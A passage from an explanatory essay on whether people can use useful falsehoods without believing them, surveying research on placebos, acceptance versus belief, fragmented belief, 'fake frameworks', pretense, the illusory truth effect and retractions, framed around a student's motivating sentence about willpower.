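Such a small average effect is hard to reconcile with the explanation that Job and colleagues proposed. Suppose half of the participants believed willpower was limited and did 0.4 standard deviations worse after the first task, while the other half were unaffected. The average effect would be 0.2, more than three times what the laboratories found. Englert and Bertrams, however, argue that the laboratories' test gave no evidence either way about whether ego depletion exists.

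If a few minutes of self-control don't use up willpower, then people who think they can carry on after a short task are right, and an experiment that persuades others of this corrects a mistake instead of giving them a useful false belief. The student's sentence may still be false, because a laboratory task lasts minutes, and someone who has studied for ten hours may be too tired to learn anything more.

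### Placebos without deception

A placebo is a treatment with no active ingredient, such as a sugar pill. Patients often feel better after taking one, and many doctors assumed that this happens only if the patient thinks the pill may contain a drug. If so, the relief would be a good example of a benefit that requires a false belief, or at least ignorance of the truth.

In 2010 Ted Kaptchuk of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues tested whether placebos help people who know they are taking them. They studied 80 people with irritable bowel syndrome. About half, chosen at random, received pills and were told that the pills were placebos and that placebos had relieved such symptoms in earlier trials. The other patients got no pills but spent as much time with the staff. After three weeks, 59% of those taking placebos reported adequate relief, compared with 35% of the others.

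The patients knew whether they were getting pills, so some of those who got none may have been disappointed and reported less relief. Later trials of open placebos have found clearer benefits for symptoms that patients report, such as pain and tiredness, than for things researchers can measure directly. Open placebos may therefore change how people feel, or how they describe it, more than they change the illness.

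Kaptchuk's group later compared open placebos with placebos given in the usual way, to patients who knew only that their pills contained either peppermint oil or nothing active. Both groups of patients improved by similar amounts, so for these symptoms, knowing that the pill was inactive didn't seem to remove the benefit. The patients may still have expected to feel better, but if they did feel better, that expectation wasn't false.

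The student could try something similar by replacing the sentence about willpower with "I do get tired, but telling myself to keep going often helps". This might not work as well, because Soares found a more accurate sentence less effective, and the placebo trials measured symptoms, not hours of study. The student could test this by tossing a coin each evening to choose between the two sentences, then comparing how much they remember the day after using each one.

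## Can a person reason within a framework without believing it?

People often reason from claims they don't believe. An accountant works out what would happen if sales halved, and a chess player prepares for a move the opponent will probably miss. If the student could use the sentence about willpower in this way, they might benefit from it without believing it, and so might not have to choose between a false belief and a true one that helps less.

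### Accepting what one doesn't believe

The philosopher Michael Bratman (1992), in *Practical reasoning and acceptance in a context*, argued that people base their decisions partly on claims they accept in one context and could reasonably refuse to accept in another. Engel (1998), in *Believing, Holding True, and Accepting*, recounts one of Bratman's examples. A woman planning to build a house gets various estimates from subcontractors. She isn't sure she can afford the whole job, so she takes the highest estimate as the cost and asks whether she has enough to start. She doesn't believe the house will cost that much, and she would reason differently if someone offered her a bet on the actual total.

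Suppose the highest estimate is £200,000, she thinks £170,000 is most likely, and she has £185,000. When deciding whether to start, she reasons as if the house will cost £200,000, so she waits. She guesses £170,000 in the bet. The two figures don't conflict, because she is stating what she believes only in the bet.

Mosterín (2002), in *Acceptance Without Belief*, quotes Bratman on three differences between belief and acceptance. People can choose what they accept, but they can't normally choose what they believe. A reasonable person's beliefs stay the same across contexts, while what they accept may change. Evidence should shape beliefs, but practical considerations, such as the consequences of a mistake, can also shape what people accept. Bratman denied that acceptance is just supposition or pretence. For example, a woman who accepts that her house will be expensive isn't merely imagining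 the expense, since she really does put off building it.

Someone can even accept two incompatible claims on the same day. Mosterín describes a new toll bridge whose future traffic is unknown. The engineer assumes unrealistically heavy traffic to make sure the bridge won't collapse, while the financial manager assumes unrealistically light traffic to make sure the tolls will cover the costs. One person could do both jobs and use both figures. This local exception works as long as each figure is used only in its own calculation. If the heavy-traffic figure were used in the revenue forecast, the bridge's owners could go bankrupt.

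L. J. Cohen drew a similar distinction in *An Essay on Belief and Acceptance* (1992). For Cohen, believing something means feeling that it is true, and accepting it means adopting a policy of using it as a premise in a particular context, whether or not it feels true. An attorney may believe that a client is guilty but accept, when pleading before a jury, that the client is innocent. Cohen also asked whether a jury's verdict should declare what the jurors involuntarily believe or what they voluntarily accept. A juror who feels sure of a defendant's guilt because of a newspaper story could still accept, in the jury room, only what the court evidence supports.

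Accepting the client's innocence as a premise doesn't settle what the attorney may say about it. If the attorney doesn't believe "my client is innocent" but wants the jurors to take it as a sincere opinion, it is a lie, even if the attorney never loses track of the truth. The guest who compliments a bad dinner has the same problem, because the harm or wrong lies in what the host is led to believe.

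Engel thinks Bratman and Cohen separate acceptance too sharply from belief. Someone who accepted that it would rain and carried an umbrella when every forecast was for sunshine would be acting strangely. Schopenhauer reportedly always sat near the door in case of fire, which Engel thinks may have been more mania than prudence. The woman building the house can choose a sensible figure only because she has some idea how likely each cost is.

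Cohen thought that self-deceivers believe one thing and accept the opposite. Engel agrees that this explains at least some cases, and calls those cases irrational because what people accept should have some connection with what they believe. On this account, the businesswoman who borrows for her failing firm could know the truth about it and merely accept that things are picking up. She would still lose the money, so a person can be harmed by what they accept even when their beliefs are accurate.

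When deciding whether to read another chapter, the student could accept that their willpower never runs out. But that sentence makes the student less cautious, unlike the woman's figure, which makes her more cautious. She also gets the whole benefit of her figure by using it in a calculation, while the student wants to feel less tired, and merely using the sentence as a premise might not do that.

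Acceptance can also turn into belief. Mosterín suggests that if someone accepts the opposite of what they believe and its predictions keep coming true, they become more likely to believe it. This is reasonable if they count the failures too. A student who remembers the evenings when tiredness passed, and forgets the ones when it didn't, could end up believing the sentence without deciding to.

### Lewis's street and railway

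Logic seems to give a reason for expecting any inconsistency to spread, because in classical logic a contradiction implies every statement whatever. Suppose someone believes both that a railway runs parallel to a street and that it doesn't. They could reason as follows:

1. The railway is parallel to the street.
2. So either the railway is parallel to the street or the moon is made of cheese.
3. The railway is not parallel to the street.
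4. So the moon is made of cheese.

Nobody reasons like this. The philosopher David Lewis, in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982), used his own mistake about Princeton to explain why. He used to think that Nassau Street ran roughly east-west, that the railway ran roughly north-south, and that the two were roughly parallel. By "roughly" he meant to within 20 degrees. The three beliefs can't all be true, because even if the street and the railway each leaned 20 degrees towards the other, they would still be 50 degrees apart.

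Lewis held that his beliefs were in overlapping fragments, and that he used different fragments in different situations. One contained the street's direction, another contained the railway's, and both contained the claim that the two were parallel. So he didn't believe the three claims taken together, and his inconsistency didn't lead him to believe everything. To reach the conclusion about the moon, he would have had to combine premises from both fragments. Lewis thought people avoid trouble with their inconsistencies by not reasoning from such mixtures. When he put the fragments together, he concluded instead that the street and the railway both ran roughly northeast-southwest.

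One false belief needn't ruin the rest, even in someone who reasons well within each fragment of their beliefs. In Yudkowsky's account, lies spread when people combine a falsehood with other things they know, but Lewis describes minds that often don't combine them. The bridge engineer does this deliberately by never using both traffic figures in one calculation.

But Lewis hadn't chosen his inconsistency, and he dropped it once he noticed it. Until then, it could have misled him. If he had thought only of the street's direction and the claim that the railway ran parallel to it, he would have concluded that the railway ran roughly east-west. Keeping fragments of belief apart stops an inconsistency from implying everything, but it doesn't correct the false belief.

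Later philosophers have used fragments to explain why people can't always use what they know. *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* describes how Elga and Rayo developed the idea that a person has access to different information under different conditions. Egan's *Fragmented Models of Belief* (2021) treats it as an open question how to judge whether someone with fragmented beliefs is rational. Critics object that talk of fragments may redescribe what people do without explaining it. If they are right, saying that the student kept the sentence in a separate fragment means little more than that the student didn't use it elsewhere, and gives no reason to expect this to continue.

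### Are religious beliefs tied to settings?

Religion might be a case where whole communities use different standards in different settings. Van Leeuwen (2014), in *Religious Credence is not Factual Belief*, cites research among the Vezo, a people of Madagascar. The Vezo treat their dead ancestors as real and powerful when they build tombs, interpret dreams or try to explain an illness, but in other contexts they treat death as the complete end of a person.

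Van Leeuwen concludes that the word "belief" covers at least two attitudes, which he calls factual belief and religious credence, much as "jade" covers two minerals. People use factual beliefs in every setting, draw on them when reasoning about what they imagine or suppose, and tend to give them up when the evidence goes against them. WGBH (2014), a Boston broadcaster, gave the example of children who pretend that Play-Doh is a cookie but know they shouldn't bite it. Anyone who imagines a pet cat on Pluto will likewise assume that the cat needs food.

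On Van Leeuwen's account, religious credences generally lack these features. People elaborate on them freely and often drop them because they have lost faith in an authority. He cites a study of people leaving cults, in which a conflict of values, such as deciding that the guru had behaved immorally, set off the final stage of doubt in 71% of cases. By contrast, someone who thinks the water cooler is full will change their mind when they see that it is empty. A review of Van Leeuwen's later book, *Religion as Make-Believe*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews gives the hypothetical example of a Jew who says at a Passover Seder that God spared "our firstborn sons", but elsewhere readily agrees that the story is historically false.

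If Van Leeuwen is right, people can live by a claim in one setting without relying on it in others. He places religious credence closer to imagining a story than to factual belief, and compares it with Bratman's notion of acceptance. But some of the settings where people rely on religious claims are practical. A Vezo family deciding what has caused an illness may choose a different remedy because of what they think about ancestors. Talmont-Kaminski raises another difficult case in a commentary on *Religious credence is not factual belief* (2016). People perform rain dances to make rain, so the weather can be evidence against what they believe about the dance.

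Neil Levy (2017) explains this differently, arguing that people rely on claims that are easy to process and neglect ones that are hard to picture. In science too, people who accept evolution and have studied it at college often draw conclusions about nature that conflict with it, because evolution is hard to imagine. Some religious ideas come to mind so easily that people have to suppress them, and even scientists show signs of suppressing creationist ideas about where species come from. In *Religious beliefs are factual beliefs*, Levy surveys evidence that beliefs on many subjects vary with context, and that supernatural beliefs often guide behaviour across contexts.

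Levy also doubts how far one of Van Leeuwen's main examples generalises. The anthropologist Tanya Luhrmann studied charismatic Christians who took a partly playful attitude to their faith and were half aware of doing so. They were whiter, richer and better educated than most of the world's believers. Van Leeuwen defended his distinction in *Two Paradigms for Religious Representation*. In a 2024 commentary, *There is more to belief than Van Leeuwen believes*, Levy argued that in many cases, but "far from all", the content of a claim explains why people don't act on it.

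The two accounts have different practical implications for the student. If Van Leeuwen is right, a distinct attitude could keep the sentence separate from the student's beliefs, and a familiar desk or ritual might help to switch that attitude on and off. If Levy is right, that separation depends on how easily the sentence comes to mind. Repeating it every evening would presumably make it come to mind more easily, including when the student is planning next week's timetable.

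### Valentine's sandbox

Valentine, a LessWrong writer involved with the Center for Applied Rationality, which runs workshops on reasoning techniques, proposed a way to set such a boundary deliberately. The proposal is part of a discussion of "fake frameworks", ways of looking at the world that people use without taking them to be literally true. In *Mythic Mode* (2018), Valentine describes looking at life as a story in which everyone has a role. Someone doing this might see the god Ares at work in a bombed city, or Apollo in a good conversation between scholars.

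Valentine thinks culture gives people roles, and that to change a role they have to experience the story from the inside rather than analyse it from outside. Valentine quotes the programmer Eric S. Raymond, who agrees that psychology can explain what he does when he calls on the gods, but says people who keep to the language of psychology can't do it.

Valentine warns that this is "playing with epistemic fire" and that anyone who tries it should use sandboxing. Programmers run untrusted software in a sandbox so that it can't damage the rest of the computer. When a reader asked how a person could do this, Valentine explained the method in a comment. With the review that the essay recommends, it has four steps:

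1. **State the criticisms.** Take an ordinary scientific view and the framework you want to try. Work out what someone who held each view would say was wrong with the other, in enough detail to show how the two conflict.
2. **Mark the boundary.** Use those criticisms to tell which view you are using and to switch between them.
3. **Set triggers.** Train yourself to notice when you enter a framework, and to check which one you are in before certain kinds of reasoning or decision.
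4. **Review from outside.** Leave the framework, leave its "insights" behind, and look at what happened in your normal way.

Valentine's example for the first two steps is the claim that consciousness collapses quantum waves. The claim mixes physics with a view in which consciousness comes first and nobody may start by assuming an objective world. Once someone finds where the two conflict, they can see that they mustn't use both to explain the same thing. This turns Lewis's advice about mixtures into a technique. Valentine makes one exception, for someone who finds a detailed mechanism connecting the two views, because they then have a scientific hypothesis and should test it.

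The student could try this with the sentence about willpower. On the ordinary view, the sentence is wrong because people get tired and stop learning. Someone who accepted the sentence would reply that the ordinary view treats every yawn as an excuse. The student could start reasoning from the sentence when they open the textbook and stop when they close it. They would check which view they were using before making any plan, and see the next morning how much they remembered.

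This method avoids part of Strohl's objection to doublethink, because sandboxing starts by finding a contradiction, whereas Strohl's trick with appointment times required not looking at one. But Valentine says that people in mythic mode shouldn't stop to ask whether a coincidence means anything. Valentine's reasons are that they can't tell in advance which coincidences are meaningful, that working it out takes too long, and that trying turns them into an analyst instead of the hero of the story. So they still practise ignoring doubts, if only for a while. Strohl feared that this would weaken the reflex of following doubts up, and a later review wouldn't necessarily restore it.

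### The trip to New York

Valentine illustrates mythic mode with a search for a teacher. After a kenshō, an experience of awakening in Zen Buddhism, Valentine wanted to study in the Rinzai tradition, which treats kenshō as the start of deeper training. There seemed to be no Rinzai teachers nearby, which Valentine took as a cue to enter mythic mode and ask what kind of character would fit.

The role of a Zen disciple seemed almost right to Valentine, who loved athletics and martial arts and so settled on the warrior-monk. Searching the internet, Valentine traced this figure to China's Shaolin Monastery, whose Chan Buddhism is the source of Zen. In mythic mode, Valentine took the connection as a sign of being on the right path. More "omens" pointed to New York City, where a Shaolin monk taught. Valentine was ready to fly the day after a workshop, but other projects delayed the trip by a week.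 The monk had been in Argentina for several weeks and returned the day Valentine landed.

Valentine admits that this is "quite possibly just confirmation bias", the tendency to notice and remember whatever fits what one already thinks. A simple calculation shows how easily a striking coincidence can turn up. If a trip has 50 details that could each seem meaningful, and each has an independent 2% chance of doing so, the chance of at least one coincidence is

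1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

The numbers are invented, but the traveller doesn't choose in advance which details will count. In mythic mode, failure wouldn't have counted against the story either. Valentine writes that the visit would succeed or prove to have been fated to fail.

Looking back from outside the framework, Valentine gives a more ordinary explanation, that spending so much time and money on the trip was a costly signal to oneself, a way of committing to meditation and exercise. Valentine learned a sequence of movements in New York and months later was still doing it almost every morning without a struggle. Valentine thinks the trip wouldn't have worked if its purpose had been to send that signal. That may be right, but Valentine couldn't compare the trip with, say, signing up for a martial arts class close to home.

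The review did bring Valentine back to an ordinary explanation, which is some evidence of containment. Its discussion of the monk was less clearly outside the framework. Valentine suggests that some part of the mind may have noticed the monk's travel dates on a website and made the other projects feel important enough to cause a delay. That is ordinary psychology, though Valentine offers no evidence for it. But Valentine also defends the coincidence with an idea from the framework under review, that the social web influences what people notice and some seeming coincidences are therefore "probably orchestrated".

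A review afterwards also relies on what the person noticed at the time, so reviewing more carefully won't recover what they missed. Someone who spent a week looking for signs will remember the monk's return better than a dozen events that led nowhere.

Valentine's broader defence is that stories already shape everyone's feelings and choices, so people who can't keep that influence contained have been in trouble since birth. This is a good reason to learn to recognise a story's influence, but a weaker reason to seek out more of it.

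### The Jordan Peterson mask

In his 2018 essay "The Jordan Peterson Mask", Jacob Falkovich applied the idea of fake frameworks to Peterson, a Canadian psychologist who draws advice from myths and the Bible. Falkovich thought Peterson was wrong about many facts, but that readers could put on his way of seeing the world like a mask to gain motivation and a sense of meaning. Falkovich compared frameworks to two maps of the same area, one better for meeting Einstein on his way to work and the other for counting the trees on a golf course.

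Falkovich's two main examples need different amounts of belief. Peterson recommends a large, low-carbohydrate breakfast for anxiety. Falkovich suspects that the breakfast has no significant effect of its own, but that the routine might help a patient who sees making it as slaying a dragon and bringing order out of chaos. He imagines Peterson adding that this won't work if the psychologist tells the patient about placebos. In this example, the patient has to believe the story, and only the psychologist knows that it is a tool.

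Falkovich's other example is the biblical story of Cain, who makes a sacrifice, gets nothing for it and turns to rage. Falkovich had once given up the gym after a year without results. The story, which he always knew was made up, taught him that he should make a better sacrifice. He read about food and exercise, and could soon bench-press 20 pounds more than the year before. This supports sandboxing much better than the breakfast example does, although he might have improved just as much by reading about exercise without thinking of Cain.

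In the discussion of the essay, one participant argued that people need a lot of accuracy to choose which accuracy to give up, and that each sacrifice makes them worse at choosing the next. For example, someone who notices that Christians have more friends might decide to believe in Jesus. To know whether this will work, they have to understand why the belief and the friendships go together, and someone who understands that could build a community without the belief. This is a strong objection to adopting a false belief for its benefits, but a weaker one to going to church for the company without believing, because a person who does that keeps the knowledge they would need to change course. They still have to judge when to go along with the framework and when to stop.

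Another commenter asked how people could tell whether they were strong enough to try. Someone who meditates might have an overwhelming experience and mistake unusual brain activity for direct knowledge of reality. A defender of such practices suggested a test with everyday emotions, asking whether you automatically believe someone is a terrible person when you are furious with them, or think someone has no faults when you fall in love with them. The defender reported still believing in standard physics as much as before.

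The commenter asked how much of this ability a person would need, and worried that the risk might grow as people went further. Someone who still believes in physics after mild experiences hasn't shown that they would after intense ones. A person whose judgement had slipped might be the last to notice, so their own report is weak evidence.

The defender also replied that well-made films, television and persuasive writing can distort what people believe too, and hardly anyone avoids them for that reason. The defender added that people can have an experience first and examine it afterwards, perhaps only seconds later, and that refusing to learn from experience also has a drawback, because some skills, like basketball, are almost impossible to learn from text alone.

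The comparison with films shows that some risk is acceptable, but not that the risks are equal. Psychologists have tested how well people keep fiction apart from belief, but even if people did this perfectly, watching a story would still differ from taking part in one. A film ends at a fixed time and seldom prompts viewers to do something like buy a plane ticket, whereas Valentine, in mythic mode, chose a destination and paid for the journey.

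Other participants wanted checks that didn't depend on a person's own judgement. The commenter gjm described how a group losing touch with reality might look. Outsiders would ask pointed questions about what had happened to the members and how it had helped them, and the members would answer indignantly and vaguely. Gjm didn't think this had happened, but saw some resemblance in the discussion.

Another commenter suggested making predictions in advance. Someone could predict how many more hours they would work over six months without burning out, or ask people who knew them, but didn't know when the practice had begun, to rate their well-being. Valentine could have done something similar before flying to New York by giving a friend a list of which events would count as signs and which would count against the story. The friend could have tallied the events while Valentine stayed in mythic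 mode.

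## How well do people keep fiction and supposition apart from belief?

The student and Valentine each chose an untruth for a purpose and had to contain it alone. People also come across untruths in games, novels and quizzes, and in news reports that turn out to be wrong. Usually nobody is lying to them, and often they know that a statement is false or might be. If the statement still changes what they believe or do elsewhere, it has spilled over, and psychologists can measure how much.

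### Pretend tea and real sugar

Children can contain a pretence from about the age of two. In an experiment by the psychologist Alan Leslie, an adult and a child pretended to fill two toy cups with tea. The adult then turned one cup upside down and asked which was empty. Both had been empty all along, but the children pointed to the upturned one.

The philosopher Tamar Szabó Gendler describes two features of such games in *On the relation between pretense and belief*. Mirroring means that the pretend world works like the real one unless the players decide otherwise, so pretend tea spills from an upturned cup. Quarantining means that events in the game have effects only in the game, so the child doesn't expect the spilled tea to make the real table wet. Children don't seem to need a sophisticated understanding of belief to pretend in this way. According to Nichols and Stich, in *A Cognitive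 Theory of Pretense*, they start pretending two years before they pass the standard tests of understanding that someone can hold a false belief.

People sometimes fail to quarantine what they imagine from what they believe. Paul Harris and his colleagues asked young children to imagine a creature in a box that the children had seen was empty. When the experimenter left the room, some of the children looked inside. Looking takes little effort, so this is only weak evidence that they believed in the creature. *Imaginative contagion* describes other cases in which imagining something has effects normally expected only from seeing or believing it. Its examples include emotions about fictional characters, which are familiar to anyone who has felt afraid during a film. They also include social priming, the claim that exposure to an idea changes how people behave soon afterwards. Later researchers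 have failed to reproduce several well-known findings of that kind.

People can also hold an accurate belief and still react as if it were false. Gendler (2008) discusses people who walk onto a very high platform. They believe it will hold, or they wouldn't step onto it, but they also feel that they must get off. Gendler calls this automatic response an "alief". In an experiment by the psychologist Paul Rozin and his colleagues, adults watched someone pour sugar into two bottles and chose which one to label "sodium cyanide". They were then less willing to drink sugar water made from that bottle, although they knew it contained sugar.

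These adults knew the label was false because they had put it there, but it still affected what they did. The student might likewise sincerely disown the sentence about willpower and still act on it.

### Does understanding a sentence mean believing it?

Children know from the start that pretend tea isn't real, but people often understand a statement before they learn that it is false. Descartes thought that people understand an idea and then decide whether to accept it. Spinoza thought that understanding an idea includes accepting it, and that rejecting it takes a further step. On his view, the mind is like a library that tags novels and leaves nonfiction untagged, so if something interrupts the librarian before a new novel is tagged, it will look like nonfiction.

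In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) tested this by interrupting people. They showed 35 students invented words in sentences such as "A twyrin is a doctor", most of them followed by the word "true" or "false". Sometimes a tone then interrupted the students, who had to press a button as fast as they could. In a later test, the students correctly identified true sentences 55% of the time without an interruption and 58% with one. For false sentences, interruptions lowered the figure from 55% to 35%. Each student saw only two false sentences with an interruption, though, so the 35% comes from about 70 answers.

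Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone later tested whether statements marked as false still affect decisions, in *You can't not believe everything you read* (1993). Participants read crime reports in which the colour of the text showed which statements were false, and then recommended prison sentences. Distracted readers recommended about eleven years when the false statements made the crime sound worse, and about six when they made it sound milder. The gap was much smaller among readers who were not distracted.

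Later experiments suggest that this happens only with some statements. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov (2005), in *Believe It or Not*, pointed out that learning a twyrin is not a doctor tells you almost nothing about what it is, whereas learning that someone does not own a television lets you picture an unusual person. In their experiment with 20 students, interruptions made people misremember false statements as true only when learning that a statement was false told them little. Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022), in *Plausibility matters*, repeated the invented-word experiment with some implausible statements and found that people seemed to treat those as false from the start.

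Other researchers think distracted people are often just guessing. Street and Kingstone (2016) let participants say they were unsure, and found no bias towards belief. Spinoza's view also implies that people need to store a tag only for false statements. But Nadarevic and Erdfelder (2019), in *More evidence against the Spinozan model*, found that distraction also weakens memory for the information that a statement is true. Nadarevic and Bell (2024), in *Remembering the truth or falsity of advertising claims*, showed 208 people claims about invented products, most with a badge marking them as true or false. After allowing for guessing, they found that people remembered both kinds of badge equally well, even when most of the claims were true.

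Spinoza's view that people automatically believe everything they understand still has defenders. The philosophical paper *Belief* argues that information people take in while distracted goes on to serve as a premise in their reasoning, as beliefs do. The results on prison terms fit this argument, but the newer experiments make Spinoza's view unlikely. There is better support for the weaker claim that a distracted person can fail to store the fact that something is false, especially when they have nothing to put in its place. This is a failure of correction, since the students who misremembered the false sentences had not been keeping them separate from their beliefs.

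The student has some protection, because they knew the sentence about willpower was false before they began using it, and knowing this is useful because it means they will need to rest. But they also use the sentence when they are tired and concentrating on a textbook, which makes it hard to correct anything.

### Facts learned from stories

Readers of *Fight Club* know that Tyler is fictional, but they may be less careful about whether to believe a character's passing remark that a certain city is a country's capital. This is reasonable, since novelists usually get such facts right.

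Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger tested this in 2003. They gave students short stories in which characters made claims about the world, some of them false, and then a general knowledge test. The students learned correct facts from the stories, but they also gave wrong answers they had read there. Many thought they had known these wrong answers before the experiment.

Knowing the right answer beforehand doesn't reliably stop people from repeating errors they read in stories. In *Creating illusions of knowledge*, Fazio, Barber and colleagues asked people general knowledge questions, then two weeks later gave them stories containing errors, such as that Franklin invented the light bulb. On a later test, people repeated some of the errors even on questions they had first answered correctly and with high confidence. They may still have remembered the right answer, but the wrong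 one sometimes came to mind first.

In experiments that Marsh and Fazio published in 2006, warning readers that the stories might contain errors did not reduce the number of errors they picked up. Readers picked up fewer when they had to look for errors in each sentence as they read, but they still picked up some. In a separate 2008 paper, the same researchers found that people picked up more errors when the stories appeared more slowly, even though this gave them more time to read.

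Readers seem to keep a story's plot separate from their beliefs, but not its background facts, because they never treat those facts as part of the pretence. This is another failure of correction, and it is a problem for fake frameworks. Someone who reads Peterson for what he says about dragons may take care not to believe in dragons and still come to believe his claims about breakfast.

Stories influence people's opinions as well as their answers to quizzes. In a 2016 meta-analysis of experiments on stories that support a particular view, Kurt Braddock and James Dillard found a correlation of .17 between reading or watching such a story and holding beliefs that fit it. The typical effect of a single story is therefore small, and it was about the same for fiction and nonfiction.

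### When repetition makes a falsehood seem true

People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. The usual explanation is that familiar statements are easier to process, and people mistake this ease for a sign of truth. In 2015 Lisa Fazio and her colleagues found that the effect persists when people know the answer, contrary to what psychologists had long assumed. Reading that a sari is the short pleated skirt worn by Scots made the claim seem truer, even to people who could say that the skirt is a kilt.

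*Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) challenged the conclusion that familiarity overrides knowledge. In one experiment, 198 people rated how interesting some statements were, then judged whether those statements and some new ones were true. Repetition increased "true" answers by 0.37 standard deviations for true statements, 0.25 for plausible falsehoods and 0.17 for obviously implausible ones. A model in which people use their knowledge first, and rely on familiarity only when knowledge fails, fitted the results better than a model with the order reversed. So knowledge seems to reduce the effect of repetition but not eliminate it.

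*Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* (Ye, Attali and colleagues, 2026), the largest analysis so far, combined 182 studies with 31,184 participants. After correcting for small studies with weak results that seemed to have gone unpublished, it estimated a small but fairly certain average effect of 0.37 standard deviations.

Repetition may make a sentence seem truer merely by making it familiar, without changing beliefs or affecting any other judgement. *Illusory implications* (Mikell and Powell, 2025) tested this by asking about implications of the repeated claims. For example, participants read the false statement that the Tour de France has taken place every year since 1903, and later judged whether it took place during the world wars. Another false statement was that no American astronaut had died since the *Challenger* explosion in 1986, and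 participants later judged whether the shuttle *Columbia* disintegrated in 2003.

Familiarity might make the claim about the wars seem truer, but it can't easily explain why people became more doubtful about *Columbia*, which did disintegrate. In the second experiment, 286 people knew that some of the statements were false and rated only how interesting they were. Reading a statement still shifted their judgements about what followed from it. The shift was roughly enough to raise the share of people calling a claim true from 50% to 57%, or to lower it to 43%. A third experiment, with 475 people and stricter checks, found a smaller effect in the same direction.

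This is the clearest evidence here of content spilling over into belief, because people drew conclusions from statements they had no good reason to accept. However, the statements were about history, and few participants would have known the answers, so the finding may not apply to the student, who knows a great deal about being tired.

The student also repeats one sentence all term, whereas participants usually see a statement only once or twice before the test. But the risk may not keep growing at the same rate. According to EBSCO's *Illusory truth effect*, researchers who repeated statements up to 27 times found that the largest increase in perceived truth came the second time people saw them. In *Truth by repetition reliably differs between people over time*, De keersmaecker, Wiernik and colleagues (2025) tested 543 people in five sessions over about a month and found that some were consistently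 more susceptible than others, so Soares and Strohl might both have described their own minds accurately.

### Retractions

People who believed a statement can keep relying on it after learning that it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. In an experiment from the 1990s, Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert had people read reports about a warehouse fire. An early report mentioned paint and gas cylinders in a cupboard, and a later one said that the cupboard had been empty. Most readers remembered the correction, but many still mentioned the paint when asked why there was so much smoke.

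The readers remembered both the error and the correction, but used the error because it explained the smoke. They relied on it less when the correction came with another explanation, such as evidence of arson. This fits Hasson and colleagues' finding that people handle a falsehood better when they know what is true instead.

In a 2020 meta-analysis of 32 studies with 6,527 participants, Nathan Walter and Riva Tukachinsky found that corrections removed most but not quite all of the influence of misinformation (r = −.05). Corrections worked less well when people had heard the misinformation several times, when it came from a source they trusted, or when time had passed before the correction. The student hears the sentence about willpower every evening from someone they trust, and may not review it until the next morning.

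### Viruses, witches and the sun

In the experiments described so far, researchers supplied the falsehood, but people also live for years with ideas that seem to conflict. Cristine Legare and Susan Gelman (2008) asked 366 children and adults in two Sesotho-speaking communities in South Africa what causes illnesses such as AIDS. Most accepted biological explanations, but many also accepted witchcraft. Adults did so more than children, even though they had learned the biology.

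In a 2012 review, Legare and colleagues described similar combinations in how people explain death and the origin of species. Some people use a natural explanation for one question and a supernatural explanation for another, which is close to Van Leeuwen's account of the Vezo. Others join the two. They might say that a virus causes AIDS, and that a witch arranged for a particular person to meet someone infected.

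These ways of thinking are stable, but only people who use biological and witchcraft explanations for separate questions keep them apart, while people who join the two mix them. Biology doesn't explain why one person caught the virus and their neighbour didn't, so it doesn't directly contradict the witchcraft explanation, and it would be misleading to call holding both a failed correction.

Andrew Shtulman and Joshua Valcarcel (2012) asked 150 college students to judge, as quickly as possible, whether 200 scientific statements were true. Some, such as "The moon revolves around the Earth", agree with both science and childhood intuition. Others, such as "The Earth revolves around the sun", agree with science but contradict childhood intuition. The students were slower and less accurate on the second kind in all ten fields tested. Shtulman and Valcarcel concluded that learning science suppresses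 earlier intuitions without replacing them.

The correction mostly works here, since the students usually gave the right answer. But the old idea still interferes with it on the same question, so the students don't keep the two fully separate. An intuition from early childhood is probably much harder to remove than a sentence rehearsed for one term. Still, being able to say why the sentence is false doesn't guarantee that a student who gives it up is free of its influence.

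### What makes leakage larger or smaller

The repetition studies give the best measurements because there are enough studies to compare conditions. The table shows estimates from Ye and colleagues. The estimates for labels and later feedback come from their supplementary analysis. A negative number means that repeated statements seemed *less* true than new ones.

| What happened when people first met the statement | Effect of repetition (standard deviations) | 95% confidence interval |
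|---|---|---|
| They only read or heard it | 0.47 | 0.34 to 0.60 |
| They did an unrelated task, such as rating how interesting it was | 0.42 | 0.34 to 0.50 |
| They judged whether it was true | 0.10 | −0.03 to 0.23 |
| They got a general warning that some statements were false | 0.34 | 0.25 to 0.43 |
| They saw a label saying that it was false | 0.27 | −0.03 to 0.57 |
| They learned afterwards that it was false | −0.90 | −1.31 to −0.50 |

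The rows come from different groups of studies that may differ in other ways, and the last two are based on only five and seven results. General warnings made no reliable difference, and Marsh and Fazio found much the same with stories. Warnings and time limits at the final test also made little difference, so what people do when they first encounter a statement seems to matter more than how carefully they judge it later.

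Judging a statement's truth straight away appears to be the most dependable protection against believing it because it is repeated. Bell, Nadarevic and colleagues (2025), in *The illusory-truth effect and its absence under accuracy-focused processing are robust*, found no effect of repetition on belief in advertising claims when people concentrated on accuracy, whether they saw few advertisements or many. *An Initial Accuracy Focus Prevents Illusory Truth* found that judging accuracy first helped only participants who had the relevant knowledge. The benefit lasted over a delay in that research, but Ye and colleagues cite other experiments in which it disappeared after about two days.

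Mattavelli, Bianchi and Motterlini (2025) found that repetition had a much smaller effect on claims phrased as questions. The student could therefore ask "Can I do another half hour?" instead of announcing that willpower never runs out, and could answer honestly each time. Checking the next morning how much they had learned would give them feedback similar to that in the last row of the table.

These precautions come from experiments with trivia, headlines and advertisements, where participants seldom cared which answer was right. They may work less well for the student, who does care.

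## Does saying what one does not believe change what one believes?

In the experiments on stories and repetition, participants read falsehoods that other people had written. Liars produce the falsehood themselves and usually want someone to believe it. There are two opposite predictions about how this affects a liar's own beliefs.

One view is that lying corrupts the liar's own beliefs. A guest who praises a bad dinner may start looking for something to like about it, and go home thinking it wasn't so bad. The other view is that skill at lying protects private belief, because someone who can convincingly profess what others demand has no need to believe it. One reader of Strohl's essay on doublethink took this second view, having lied easily and hidden their atheism from a hostile father without feeling guilty. The reader thought people who feel terrible when they lie are worse off, because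 if they have to profess in public a belief they don't hold, they must either talk themselves into it or live with a bad conscience.

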